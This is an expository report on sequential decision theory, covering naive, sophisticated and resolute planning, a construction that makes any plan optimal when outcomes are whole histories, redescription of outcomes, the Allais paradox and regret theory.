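# Fine-grained outcome descriptions and whether they make dynamic consistency trivial

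## Decision trees, plans and three ways of choosing in sequence

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and values. One branch deals with sequences of choices, where an early choice determines which later ones she faces. People in such situations make plans and often abandon them. For example, someone decides on Monday to study on Friday evening, but on Friday she goes to a party instead. If she has learned nothing new in the meantime, many theorists count this as a failure of rationality, because her choices are inconsistent over time.

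She might reply that a party at the end of a hard week is a different outcome from the one she turned down on Monday, so she has not been inconsistent. Sometimes this reply is plainly fair. But if an agent can always give it, whatever she planned and then did, a requirement of consistency over time rules nothing out. Whether she can always give it depends on how much detail an outcome may contain, and making that question precise takes a few definitions.

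### Trees, outcomes and plans

Theorists draw a sequence of choices as a decision tree, from left to right. Squares mark choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and circles mark chance nodes, where an event outside her control determines the branch. Each path leads to an outcome, which is what the agent ends up with, described in as much detail as the theory allows. A history is a complete path, including every choice and chance event on it.

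*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) uses the example of a walker in the Lake District. She can buy a newspaper today for tomorrow's forecast, and before setting out she chooses whether to take a waterproof. The walk is worth 10 to her in rain and 15 in dry weather if she takes it, and 5 and 20 if she doesn't. Buying the newspaper lowers each of these values by 1.

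A plan fixes a choice for every choice point in the tree. "Buy the paper, take the waterproof if it forecasts rain, otherwise leave it" is strictly incomplete, because it omits what the walker would do about the waterproof if she had not bought the paper, a point she never reaches if she follows the plan. Usage varies. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, calls the full list a "complete strategy" and uses "strategy" for the list without entries for points that the plan's own choices rule out. The full list is the useful one here because an agent often has to ask what she would do at a point to decide whether to avoid it.

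Once the walker fixes a plan, what she gets depends only on the forecast and the weather. The plan therefore amounts to a prospect, which assigns either outcomes to the possible states of the world or probabilities to outcomes.

### Expected utility and the sure-thing principle

Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, ranks prospects by a weighted average. If state s has probability p(s), and prospect f gives the outcome f(s) in that state, with utility u(f(s)), then

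EU(f) = Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)).

Suppose the probability of rain is ½. Without the newspaper, taking the waterproof has an expected utility of ½ · 10 + ½ · 15 = 12.5, and leaving it behind also has an expected utility of 12.5. If the forecast is always right, buying the newspaper and acting on it has an expected utility of ½ · 9 + ½ · 19 = 14, so the newspaper is worth buying.

The formula has a consequence that much of the later dispute turns on. When two acts give the same outcome in some state, that state adds the same amount to both sums and drops out of the comparison. This is the sure-thing principle: preference between two acts does not depend on states in which both give the same outcome. It sounds harmless, and many people violate it. The best-known violation is the Allais paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents with a hundred numbered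 tickets, one of them drawn at random:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

People tend to prefer L2 to L1, and L3 to L4. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries. In the other columns, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4, so an agent who obeys the sure-thing principle cannot have both preferences.

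### Three conditions on choice over time

So far nothing links an agent's preferences to what she does as she moves through a tree. Three conditions supply the link.

Dynamic consistency requires that at each later choice point the agent carries out the plan she preferred at the start. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, points out that some work by the economist Peter Hammond contains a much weaker notion, on which later choices need only fit some plan, whether or not she preferred it at the start. Any sequence of choices carries out some plan, so an agent can violate the stronger requirement but not the weaker one.

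Subtree separability requires that choice depend only on the part of the tree still ahead. Huntley and Troffaes illustrate it with a diner who can take scones now or move on to a choice between cake and ice cream. If her solution to the whole problem is to refuse the scones and then have ice cream, she must also pick ice cream when she is offered only cake and ice cream from the start.

Under reduction, an agent values a plan exactly as she values the one-off prospect it amounts to, however many steps the plan takes. If the walker prefers a single bet that yields 9 in rain and 19 in dry weather to setting out without a forecast, she must also prefer the plan of buying the paper and following its forecast.

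### Ana's Friday

Ana has an exam coming. On Monday she can pay to be locked in to study on Friday, or she can leave Friday open and decide then. On Monday, she values leaving it open and studying at 10, the paid lock-in at 8 (she studies but loses the fee), and leaving it open and going to a party at 0. By Friday her values have shifted, and she values the party at 6 and studying at 4. Only the order of the values within each day matters, so Monday's numbers don't need to be comparable with Friday's.

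Such reversals are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* traces many of them to the way people discount the future. People value a reward more as it gets closer, so they can come to prefer a small reward close at hand to a larger, later one, even though they preferred the larger one when both were far off. In this case, the smaller reward is the party on Friday night, and the larger one is the benefit of studying, which comes some weeks later.

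Ana's choices depend on what kind of planner she is. A naive planner chooses what looks best at each point, without predicting her later choices. On Monday the naive Ana sees values of 10, 8 and 0, aims for the 10 and leaves Friday's choice open. On Friday she compares 6 with 4 and goes to the party. By Monday's values she ends up with 0, when she could have had 8.

A sophisticated planner predicts her later choices and picks the best option given that prediction. She uses backward induction, which means working backwards from the end of the tree. She predicts that if she leaves Friday open, she will go to the party. On Monday she is choosing between 8 with the lock-in and 0 without it, so she pays for the lock-in.

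A resolute planner adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out because she adopted it. The resolute Ana makes the same forecast about what she will want on Friday, but she leaves Friday open. When Friday comes, she studies, even though the party then appeals to her more.

| Planner | Monday | Friday | Worth, by Monday's values | Condition given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | leaves Friday open | party | 0 | dynamic consistency |
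| Sophisticated | pays for the lock-in | studies | 8 | reduction |
| Resolute | leaves Friday open | studies | 10 | subtree separability |

The last column follows Lotito's analysis. The sophisticated entry is the least obvious. If Ana could settle the whole week on Monday with one irrevocable choice, she would take "open, then study" over everything else. When she has to choose on both Monday and Friday, the sophisticated Ana rejects that plan because she does not believe she would carry it out. The resolute Ana breaks separability because she studies on Friday, but would go to the party if she faced the same two options without an earlier choice on Monday.

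The trouble can also arise when an agent's tastes stay fixed but her preferences violate expected utility theory. Lotito illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice. The agent first faces a draw that leaves her with nothing with probability 66/100. Otherwise she chooses between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. From the start of the tree, planning to gamble amounts to L3 and planning to take the sure money amounts to L4, and she prefers L3. If she reaches the choice, however, she prefers the certain $2,400. At the outset she also has a third option, which pays $2,401 with probability 34/100 and $1 otherwise, and she ranks it between L3 and L4. The naive planner plans to gamble but then takes the sure money. She ends up with L4, which is a dollar worse than the third option whether she is lucky or not. The sophisticated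 planner takes the third option, while the resolute planner gambles as planned.

Sources differ on whether resolute choice offers anything distinctive when tastes change. Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot stay with the sirens, faces a decision tree with the same structure as Ana's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, resolute choice does not differ from sophisticated choice in his case, because his attitudes change along the way. Lotito, however, applies resolute choice to changing tastes in Hammond's example of a man deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The example of the resolute Ana follows Lotito's usage.

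### Why the differences matter

Each planner can be criticized, though the criticisms are not equally strong. The naive Ana can be criticized for ending up with the outcome she ranked last of the three on Monday. She may ask why her Monday values should be the standard, since on Friday she got what she wanted. The naive gambler in McClennen's case can't give that answer, because he never prefers having a dollar less. The sophisticated Ana can be criticized for waste, because she pays a fee to stop herself from doing something she could simply not do.

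A more basic objection to the resolute Ana is that on Friday she chooses what she likes less. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory questions whether it even makes sense to choose against one's preferences for the sake of an earlier plan. If Ana cares about honouring commitments, the entry adds, that concern arguably belongs in the description of the outcomes, in which case her preferences on Friday already reflect it. McClennen describes resolute choice as cooperation between a present self and her future selves. According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), the weakness of this view is psychological, because it is unclear whether people can actually cooperate in this way. Sophisticated choice needs no such cooperation, since each later self only has to do what she will want to do anyway.

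According to Bradley and Stefánsson in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, someone who takes naive choice to be rational must give up dynamic consistency as a requirement, and someone who takes resolute choice to be rational must give up separability. They report that most decision theorists favor sophisticated choice. Which kind of choice is rational also matters for expected utility theory, because Hammond's theorem derives expected utility from conditions like these.

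The planners also differ in observable ways. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) shows which records of choice are compatible with the naive model and which with the sophisticated one. The naive model can be tested even though nobody can see what a naive agent was planning. Suppose that everything still open to an agent after her first move in one problem was also available at the start of a second, where her first move ruled all of it out. If she is naive, she must have preferred whatever she was aiming at in the second problem to whatever she was aiming at in the first. Several such inferences can contradict one another, in which case the naive model is false of her.

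That inference works only if the things she passed up in the second problem are the same things she could still have had in the first. The table for Ana relies on a similar assumption. Its coarse outcomes include studying, partying and the fee, but not what she had planned, what she had turned down or how she felt about it. A fine-grained description would add facts like these. "Going to the party" could then be several different outcomes, depending on what came before it, and the entries in the table's last column might no longer be correct.

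### What "consequentialism" means

The word "consequentialism" is common in the literature and has several meanings. Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes the opening of Hammond's 1988 paper, where it is the hypothesis that "acts are valued by their consequences". Hammond's abstract for the same paper, listed in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, gives a more technical definition, on which behaviour is consequentialist if the consequences it selects do not depend on the structure of the tree. This is close to reduction. For Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, a consequentialist is a decision maker who ignores the history in the tree, which is subtree separability. Bradley and Stefánsson use the word in the same way.

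Hammond also has a condition much like subtree separability, which he calls "consistency". Huntley and Troffaes show that it is their requirement that the solution to a subtree not depend on the larger tree around it. They also find that Hammond's informal account of consequentialism is stronger than the mathematical definition in his proofs. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), McClennen finds that Hammond's single principle combines several of McClennen's own separate conditions. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, draws a simpler distinction between the idea that only what the agent values should determine her choices and the idea that choice is forward-looking.

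One of the two ideas can hold without the other, so they need separate names. This report uses "subtree separability" for the forward-looking condition and "consequentialism" only for the thesis that an agent values acts by their outcomes and nothing else. How restrictive that thesis is depends on what an outcome may include. Perea imagines a quarrel with a friend, Barbara. You have decided to leave the room, and you would slam the door if you believed that she would have shouted at you had you stayed, but leave quietly if you believed she would not have. If outcomes record only what people actually did, you care about something besides outcomes. If they also include what Barbara would have done, the same preferences make you a consequentialist.

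## How richer outcome descriptions make any sequence of choices consistent

Once an outcome may include what Barbara would have done, there is little reason to exclude what the agent herself did on the way to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the obvious argument that a good model of preference should include in its outcomes everything that matters to the agent. How Ana came to be at the party may well matter to her. If outcomes are therefore whole histories, two paths through a tree count as different outcomes even if both end at the same party with the same amount of money. For any plan, however foolish, one can then write down a utility function that makes it the best one.

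### The construction

Take a finite decision tree and any full plan for it, and call the plan π. For each history h, let D(h) be the number of choices on h that differ from π's entry at that point, and set

u(h) = −D(h).

Assign utility 0 to a history that follows π throughout, and lower the utility by 1 for each departure from π. The option π specifies at each choice point is then strictly better than every alternative.

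To prove it, suppose the agent is at some choice point and has already made d departures from π. If she follows π from here on, she makes no further departures, however chance events turn out. Every history she might end up on then has utility −d, so her expected utility is −d. If she picks any other option, she adds one departure for certain. Her later choices can add more but can't remove any, so every history she might end up on has utility at most −(d + 1), and her expected utility is also at most −(d + 1). Following π is therefore better by at least 1. The argument holds for any d, so returning to π is best even at points that π would never reach.

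Only π passes this test at every point, because any other plan prescribes a different choice at some point and has a lower expected utility than π there. If plans are compared only at the start of the tree, other plans can tie with π, but only if they lead to the same behaviour. A plan that has a probability p > 0 of departing from π has an expected utility of at most −p, compared with 0 for π. A plan that differs from π only at points it never reaches also has an expected utility of 0.

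The three kinds of planner now act alike. The naive planner looks for the best plan available at each point and always finds that it is to follow π. The sophisticated planner works backwards: at the last choice points she predicts that she will follow π, since anything else costs her, and the same reasoning applies one step earlier, and so on back to the start. The resolute planner adopts π and carries it out, and she never has to choose against her current preferences to do so. The planners differ only when what the agent wants at one point conflicts with what she wants at another, and here nothing conflicts. (The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has given a version of this construction for artificial agents.)

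### Ana's three histories

Ana's tree has three histories, and the construction yields one fixed set of utilities over them for each of the three behaviours.

| What Ana does | Open, then party | Open, then study | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves Friday open and goes to the party | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Pays for the lock-in; would go to the party if Friday were open | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Leaves Friday open and studies | −1 | 0 | −1 |

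In the first row, the party is the best outcome on both Monday and Friday, so Ana chooses it whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute. The same is true of free study in the third row. In the middle row, a naive Ana pays for the lock-in because it has the highest utility. A sophisticated Ana predicts that if Friday were left open she would choose the party (−1) over studying (−2), and she also pays because the lock-in gives her 0. A resolute Ana plans to pay and does so.

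The middle row has to rank free study last, whatever numbers we choose. Paying to study must beat both of the other histories, and the party must beat studying on an open Friday, because Ana predicts that she would choose it. This Ana would rather pay to study, or not study at all, than study for free, whereas the Ana of the original example ranked free study first on Monday. The axioms of expected utility theory allow this odd ranking because they concern only how preferences fit together, not what people should want. One can even make sense of the ranking, since perhaps Ana finds an evening of studying by willpower more miserable than either alternative.

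If one of these rankings is really Ana's, the earlier criticisms no longer apply. The Ana who went to the party got her favourite outcome. The Ana who paid the fee didn't waste it, because it bought what she most wanted. The Ana who studied on the open Friday did what she liked best at the time.

The rankings match what Ana does but not what she says she wants. The first row puts the party first all week, but on Monday Ana ranked it last. Keeping her Monday report requires splitting the party into two outcomes. On this account, she gave the lowest rank on Monday to a party she had planned to attend, and on Friday she enjoyed a party she drifted into after intending to study. Her Monday and Friday preferences then concern different outcomes and no longer conflict. Whether these can legitimately count as two outcomes depends on the limits placed on redescription.

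### One sequence, one plan, many trees

"Any behaviour can be made consistent" can mean several things, and they are not equally easy to establish.

A single observed sequence of choices is easy to rationalise, because the choices all lie on one history and it is enough to rank that history first. Suppose an observer sees Ana pay for the lock-in and knows nothing else about her. Any ranking with the lock-in on top fits what the observer saw, whether free study comes second or last.

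A whole plan constrains the ranking more, because it includes what Ana would have done on the Friday she never faced. That hypothetical choice pushed free study to the bottom of the ranking. The construction shows that every such plan fits some ranking of histories, as long as the plan concerns only one tree.

Choices in different trees may not fit a single ranking of histories. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb who chooses between shares in pairs. He takes Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. Each pair is a tree with one choice point, and the history "buys Fiat" occurs in two of them. No single ranking of histories fits all three choices, because they form a cycle. Filipović shows that redescribing the outcomes easily removes the cycle. If Fiat is split into "Fiat when the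 alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", the first can go at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom. The same method works for any cycle, but the outcome then includes the option Herb turned down, which isn't part of the path he took.

Chance events that didn't happen can also require a richer outcome description. Suppose McClennen's gambler doesn't have the third option. She is resolute, so she gambles as planned if she survives the first draw, in which 66 of the 100 tickets leave her with nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay $2,400, she is planning a choice between the first two Allais lotteries, and with the usual preferences she plans to take the sure money and does so. The two trees are identical from the choice point onwards, and the path to that point is the same in both. Yet she chooses differently, so no ranking of histories can make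 each choice strictly the better one. To accommodate her choices, the outcome description must also record what the 66 tickets would have paid.

Including the whole decision tree in each outcome's description makes any sequence of choices consistent. Suppose an agent follows an arbitrary plan in each tree, and define an outcome as a tree T together with a history h in it. If u(T, h) is minus the number of choices in h that depart from the plan for T, this single utility function makes her behaviour optimal in every tree. Because no outcome occurs in two trees, her choices in one don't restrict her choices in another. For the same reason, tests that compare choices across problems, such as the test of the naive model in *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models*, no longer constrain behaviour.

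### What the result assumes

The construction needs a stable utility function, because the old conflict would return if the ranking of histories could change between Monday and Friday. It needs little else. At each choice point, following π leads to a better history than departing from it, however chance events turn out, so even an agent with badly mistaken beliefs about the probabilities would follow π.

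Most utility functions over histories are not built around a plan in this way, and for these an agent must meet two more conditions to be sure of carrying out what she planned. She must rank plans by expected utility over histories, and she must learn by ordinary conditioning. That means that when she finds out which branch she is on, she gives the excluded histories a probability of zero and scales up the rest in proportion. Suppose a chance event will put her on exactly one of several branches i. The value of a plan before the event is then an average of its values afterwards,

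EU(plan) = Σᵢ P(i) · EU(plan from i).

Replacing the continuation on any possible branch with a better one raises the sum, so each continuation in a plan that is best at the start is still best when the agent reaches it. This can fail if the agent doesn't update her beliefs by conditioning. Suppose the walker in the Lake District plans to take her waterproof if the newspaper forecasts rain, but becomes more confident of sunshine when she reads such a forecast. She may then leave the waterproof at home, although nothing she values has changed.

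An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that arguments from decision trees assume the agent expects her preferences over final outcomes to stay the same, except for changes that follow from her learning rule. These arguments test a decision rule and a learning rule together.

The result also leaves room for real inconsistency. It establishes that some utility function over histories fits what an agent does, and that function need not be hers. McClennen's naive gambler, back in the original tree, cares only about money, yet he ends up a dollar worse off in either case than if he had taken the third option. For every utility function that rises with money,

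0.34 · u($2,401) + 0.66 · u($1) > 0.34 · u($2,400) + 0.66 · u($0).

So no stable utility for money makes his behaviour optimal. Including histories in the outcome descriptions helps only if he cares about something besides money, and by assumption he doesn't. The same is true of Herb. Filipović stipulates that Herb's only objective is a higher return, and a Fiat share yields the same return whichever share he turned down to get it.

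*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) quotes James Dreier's 1996 argument that preferences are not rational merely because someone could rationalise them by crediting the agent with an unusual extra preference. If the agent doesn't have that preference, the apparent violation is real. This seems right, but it helps only a critic who has evidence of what the agent cares about besides the agent's choices. A critic can't tell from choices alone whether a gambler wants money and made a mistake or values the history he ended up with.

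### Early warnings

Soon after the first counterexamples to expected utility appeared, decision theorists noticed the danger of redescribing outcomes to fit the theory. Baccelli and Mongin collect three warnings, including these two. In 1968, Howard Raiffa set out a redescription of the Allais choices without endorsing it, and complained that its flexibility meant "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975, Amos Tversky considered a reply to the same paradox in terms of regret, and concluded that if nothing constrains how consequences are interpreted, they can always be made to fit the axioms, and the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

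In 1979, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson discussed a different axiom, one of the postulates from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility. Roughly, it requires that which of two events a person prefers to bet on should not depend on the size of the prize. They warned that the postulate would be a tautology if theorists redefined the consequences every time someone appeared to violate it. They sensibly wanted a balance between redefining consequences and letting a violation stand, but their remark doesn't specify where that balance lies.

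Tversky's word "normative" matters most for the dispute about planning. Just as a descriptive theory that fits all behaviour predicts nothing, a norm that nobody can break gives no guidance. Filipović explains why this is especially damaging for the usual philosophical reading of decision theory, which descends from David Hume and holds that no preference is irrational in itself and that rationality only forbids inconsistent sets of preferences. Without the consistency requirements, a Humean has no grounds for criticizing Herb, though a theorist with other standards of rationality could still have some.

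### Vacuity and freedom

Baccelli and Mongin separate two complaints within the worry about triviality. The first concerns the theorist's freedom, because so many facts could go into an outcome that some selection of them will fit whatever the agent does. The second is the logical point that, after redescription, an axiom may hold only vacuously, because it no longer applies to the case.

An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows that the second complaint can hold even when the first does not. A polite guest never takes the largest piece of cake. From a small, a medium and a large piece she takes the medium one, and from a small and a medium piece she takes the small one. This violates the contraction property, a basic condition on choice which requires that someone who chooses an option from a set also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. The natural redescription distinguishes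 "the medium piece, with a larger one left for others" from "the medium piece, the largest there is". Few people would call this an abuse of the theorist's freedom, since the guest cares about exactly this difference. But under the new description, the option she chose from the first set is not in the second, so the contraction property does not constrain her two choices.

Baccelli and Mongin want more from a successful redescription. Given one of the agent's preferences, the axiom should imply the other, so that the counterexample becomes a confirming case. They compare this to explanation, where a premise that holds vacuously explains nothing. They also consider a more developed formal theory, published by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in 2009, in which a norm rules out some of the options in each set and the agent chooses from the rest. Baccelli and Mongin restate the contraction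 property so that it constrains only choices the norm permits. The guest satisfies the restated property, but again vacuously, because the norm forbids her to take the medium piece when no larger one is there.

Ana's tree shows the opposite combination. Dynamic consistency does apply to her Monday and Friday choices, and once she has one of the rankings in the table, she satisfies it in substance, because she prefers a plan at the start and carries it out. This is easy to achieve because the theorist was free to pick the ranking after seeing what she did. Subtree separability, which compares a choice on its own with the same choice inside a larger tree, becomes vacuous when outcomes record the whole tree, because the two choices then never have the same outcomes.

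Limiting the theorist's freedom may therefore not be enough. A rule that allows only reasonable distinctions between outcomes would exclude Herb's but allow the guest's, so the contraction property would still not constrain her choices. Baccelli and Mongin raise this objection against the philosophers who have proposed such rules. The objection seems weaker in cases like Ana's, where the axiom applies and the only question is which ranking she really has.

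### Accepting the result

The other response is to accept that no agent can violate expected utility theory but deny that this is a defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view treats the theory as an organising principle for characterising an agent's desires and beliefs, not as a standard that agents pass or fail. The encyclopedia credits the view especially to the philosopher of economics Francesco Guala.

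Guala's own example is the Ultimatum Game, a laboratory game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum such as €10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Players who want only money should accept any positive offer, so the first player should offer almost nothing. In the original experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues, the average offer was about 35 percent of the sum, and second players refused about a tenth of the offers. When the experimenters repeated the game a week later, offers fell slightly and refusals rose to about 30 percent. In *Esperimenti paradigmatici*, the Italian version of a paper he published in English in 2008, Guala denies that these refusals count against the theory of rational choice. The theory is a conditional claim that if people have certain preferences and beliefs, they will act in a certain way. Hardly anyone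 doubts that a player who turns down €2 is acting on her preferences, and the game is useful because it reveals those preferences. Researchers have since used it to measure them. Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga of Peru made less equal offers than Western players and refused unequal ones less often.

On this reply, if Ana goes to the party on Friday, an observer learns something about what she values and has no grounds for accusing her of inconsistency. That is a reasonable way to study people, but anyone who adopts it can no longer criticise naive planners, including the gambler who loses a dollar whatever happens. Many rankings also fit the same behaviour, as the observer who only sees Ana pay for the lock-in discovers, so anyone who wants to learn her desires from her choices needs some further reason to prefer one ranking to another.

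*Has Game Theory Been Refuted?* (Guala 2005) rejects both the claim that game theory is a tautology and the claim that it can absorb any observed choice by refining the players' preferences. According to Guala's paper on the Ultimatum Game, a proper test would first measure people's preferences outside strategic situations, then check whether the theory predicts their play from those measurements. A theory can fail such a test only if the outcomes people ranked in the first setting occur again in the second, which never happens when the description of every outcome includes the whole tree around it.

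## Writing forgone options, regret and risk into outcomes

Herb's cycle disappeared once the description of each share also named the share he had turned down. Herb wanted only a higher return, so he had no reason to care which share he had turned down. Other people sometimes care about what else they could have had. If an outcome can include the option they gave up, it can also include their regret about it and the risk they ran.

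### The cake and the invitation

Sen's polite guest violates the contraction property because she stops choosing the medium slice of cake once the large one is gone. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this property is more basic than transitivity. Anyone who compares options in pairs and chooses one that no other option beats satisfies it, even if her comparisons aren't transitive.

In another of Sen's cases, an acquaintance invites someone to tea. She goes if her only options are tea and staying at home, but she stays at home if the acquaintance also offers her cocaine. This also violates the contraction property, because she chooses to stay at home when there are two alternatives but not when one of them is withdrawn.

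Adding the menu to the outcome removes this violation, as it removed the guest's, because "tea, when tea is the only offer" and "tea, when cocaine is also on offer" become different outcomes. It also removes the violation when someone, for no reason, picks coffee from coffee, tea and water but tea from coffee and tea.

The tea case can be explained without writing the forgone option into the outcome. The woman cares about what she learns about her acquaintance from the offer. If a neighbour had told her about the cocaine, she would have stayed at home even when offered only tea. Baccelli and Mongin describe a 2001 model by Walter Bossert that captures this. Before she hears of any cocaine, "going for tea" could mean tea in a house where nobody uses it or tea in a house where somebody does. She ranks tea in the first kind of house above staying at home, and staying at home above tea in the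 second kind. She also prefers taking her chances to staying at home. Once she is offered cocaine, she knows the house is the second kind, so one fixed ranking explains both why she accepts when offered only tea and why she stays at home when cocaine is offered too.

Baccelli and Mongin object that the contraction property still holds only vacuously, because the uncertain visit is not on the second menu. That hardly seems a defect here, since she learned something between the two choices. The walker in the Lake District might likewise pack differently after reading the forecast.

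The polite guest learns nothing new when a third slice appears, so the forgone slice has to matter to her for its own sake. Baccelli and Mongin mention a more drastic way to describe her options, by rank alone, as "largest", "next-to-largest" and "smallest". They count this as another vacuous rescue, but that seems too quick. If "next-to-largest" names the same outcome on both menus, the guest chooses it from the larger menu and again from the smaller one, as the contraction property requires. This description merges outcomes as well as splitting them, since it treats a small slice out of two and a medium slice out of three as the same outcome. It therefore rules out her preferring a bigger next-to-largest slice to a smaller one, a preference she probably has.

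### A penalty for the unlucky ticket

Maurice Allais put his choices forward in 1953 as an argument about what is rational, not as a prediction about what people do. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. A common dollar version again has a hundred tickets, but much larger prizes than $2,400 and $2,500:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
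| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

The usual choices are A over B and D over C. Suppose that nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2. Then

EU(A) = 1, EU(B) = 0.10 · 1.2 + 0.89 · 1 = 1.01,

EU(C) = 0.11 · 1 = 0.11, EU(D) = 0.10 · 1.2 = 0.12.

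An expected utility maximiser with these utilities takes B and D. Other utilities could make her take A and C, but none can make her take A and D, because both choices depend only on whether 0.11 · u($1 million) is larger than 0.10 · u($5 million) + 0.01 · u($0).

Allais gave two reasons for choosing A and D anyway. He thought the certainty of a large gain was worth having, and only A offers it. He also thought that the same 1% chance of getting nothing weighs differently in the two choices, because in B it is the only chance of getting nothing, while in D it adds to an 89% chance that C also has.

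The redescription makes regret part of the outcome. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 11 gets nothing after turning down a certain million, and she will regret it, so that outcome has a utility of −r instead of 0. Lottery B is now worth 1.01 − 0.01r, which is less than A's value of 1 only if r is greater than 1. If it is, and D's outcomes are unchanged, she takes A and D. This doesn't violate the sure-thing principle, because B and D no longer have the same outcome on ticket 11.

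A penalty above 1 is large, because winning a million raises this agent's utility only from 0 to 1. The regret must hurt her more than a million dollars would please her. If someone could offer her the outcomes as prizes, she would rather have nothing for certain than toss a coin between a plain million and "nothing, after refusing a million".

The figure depends on how much she wants the larger prize. If $5 million has a utility of v, she prefers D to C when v is above 1.1, and A to B when r is above 10v − 11. With v at 1.11, a penalty of just over 0.1 is enough, while with v at 2 it has to exceed 9. So regret is a more believable explanation when the top prize is only slightly better than the middle one. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled data from 83 experiments and found that Allais's pattern of choices is fragile. It tends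 to appear when the payoffs are high and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. This fits the regret account, though other explanations could fit it equally well.

### Applying the penalty evenly

So far the penalty applies to only one of the many outcomes that could cause regret, and Baccelli and Mongin complain that this leaves the redescription incomplete. Someone who takes the certain million and then sees ticket 7 drawn has missed another four million, and she may regret that too. Someone who chooses D and draws ticket 11 gets nothing when C would have paid a million, just as someone who chooses B and loses gets nothing when A would have paid a million.

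Suppose regret depends only on what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. Let missing a million cost r and missing the extra four million cost s. The four lotteries are then worth:

| Lottery | Value with regret applied evenly |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1 − 0.10s |
| B | 1.01 − 0.01r |
| C | 0.11 − 0.10s |
| D | 0.12 − 0.01r |

She prefers A to B only if r is greater than 1 + 10s, and D to C only if r is less than 1 + 10s, so she can't have both preferences, however strong her regret is.

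Defenders of the redescription can explain why they treat D differently. Someone who loses with D can tell herself that most of the other tickets would also have left her with nothing, while someone who loses with B has no such comfort. Defenders also don't have to appeal to regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson on which winning nothing is worse if choosing differently would have guaranteed a win, and a person could hold this view without expecting to feel regret. On this theory the penalty applies only to B, because C does not guarantee a win. This answers the charge of uneven treatment better than regret does, but the penalty must still be greater than 1.

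Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, give a further argument against singling out B's unlucky ticket. They split each risky lottery into two draws. The second draw is a small lottery l, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. B is then an 11% chance of playing l and an 89% chance of $1 million, and D is an 11% chance of playing l and an 89% chance of nothing. If one person in B and another in D both reach l and lose, each could have won $5 million in the second draw. Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why only one of them should feel bad about it, since the prizes of the first draw are by then in the past. Yet the redescription requires a difference between them, unless its defender denies that the two-draw lottery is equivalent to the original. Standard expected utility theory treats the two as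 equivalent.

The argument works well against disappointment with the second draw. It is weaker against someone who cares about the certain million she gave up, because "bygones are bygones" restates subtree separability, and the dispute is about whether an agent must accept that principle. (Placing a choice between the two draws turns the lotteries into a tree like McClennen's.) Still, people do seem to find the argument somewhat persuasive. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the Allais pattern is more likely when experimenters present the lotteries as plain lists of probabilities than when they present them in compound form.

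### Regret theory

A stipulated penalty on one ticket is not yet a theory of regret. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published one in 1982. They value an outcome x, when the rejected option would have given y, at

m(x, y) = u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)).

The function R is increasing, and R(0) = 0. It is negative when the rejected option would have done better (regret) and positive when the rejected option would have done worse (which Loomes and Sugden call rejoicing). The agent chooses the option with the higher expected value of m.

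To see how this treats Allais's choices, leave out rejoicing and let regret equal twice the square of the utility missed. Missing a million then costs 2, and missing the extra four million costs 2 · 0.2² = 0.08. The results depend on whether one ticket settles both lotteries in a pair or each lottery has a draw of its own:

| Lottery | One ticket settles both | Separate draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
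| A | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| C | 0.102 | −0.147 |
| D | 0.100 | −0.078 |

She takes A and C with one shared ticket, but A and D, as Allais would, with separate draws. She switches to D because separate draws allow C to lose when D wins, which happens about 9% of the time and is the most painful result in either pair.

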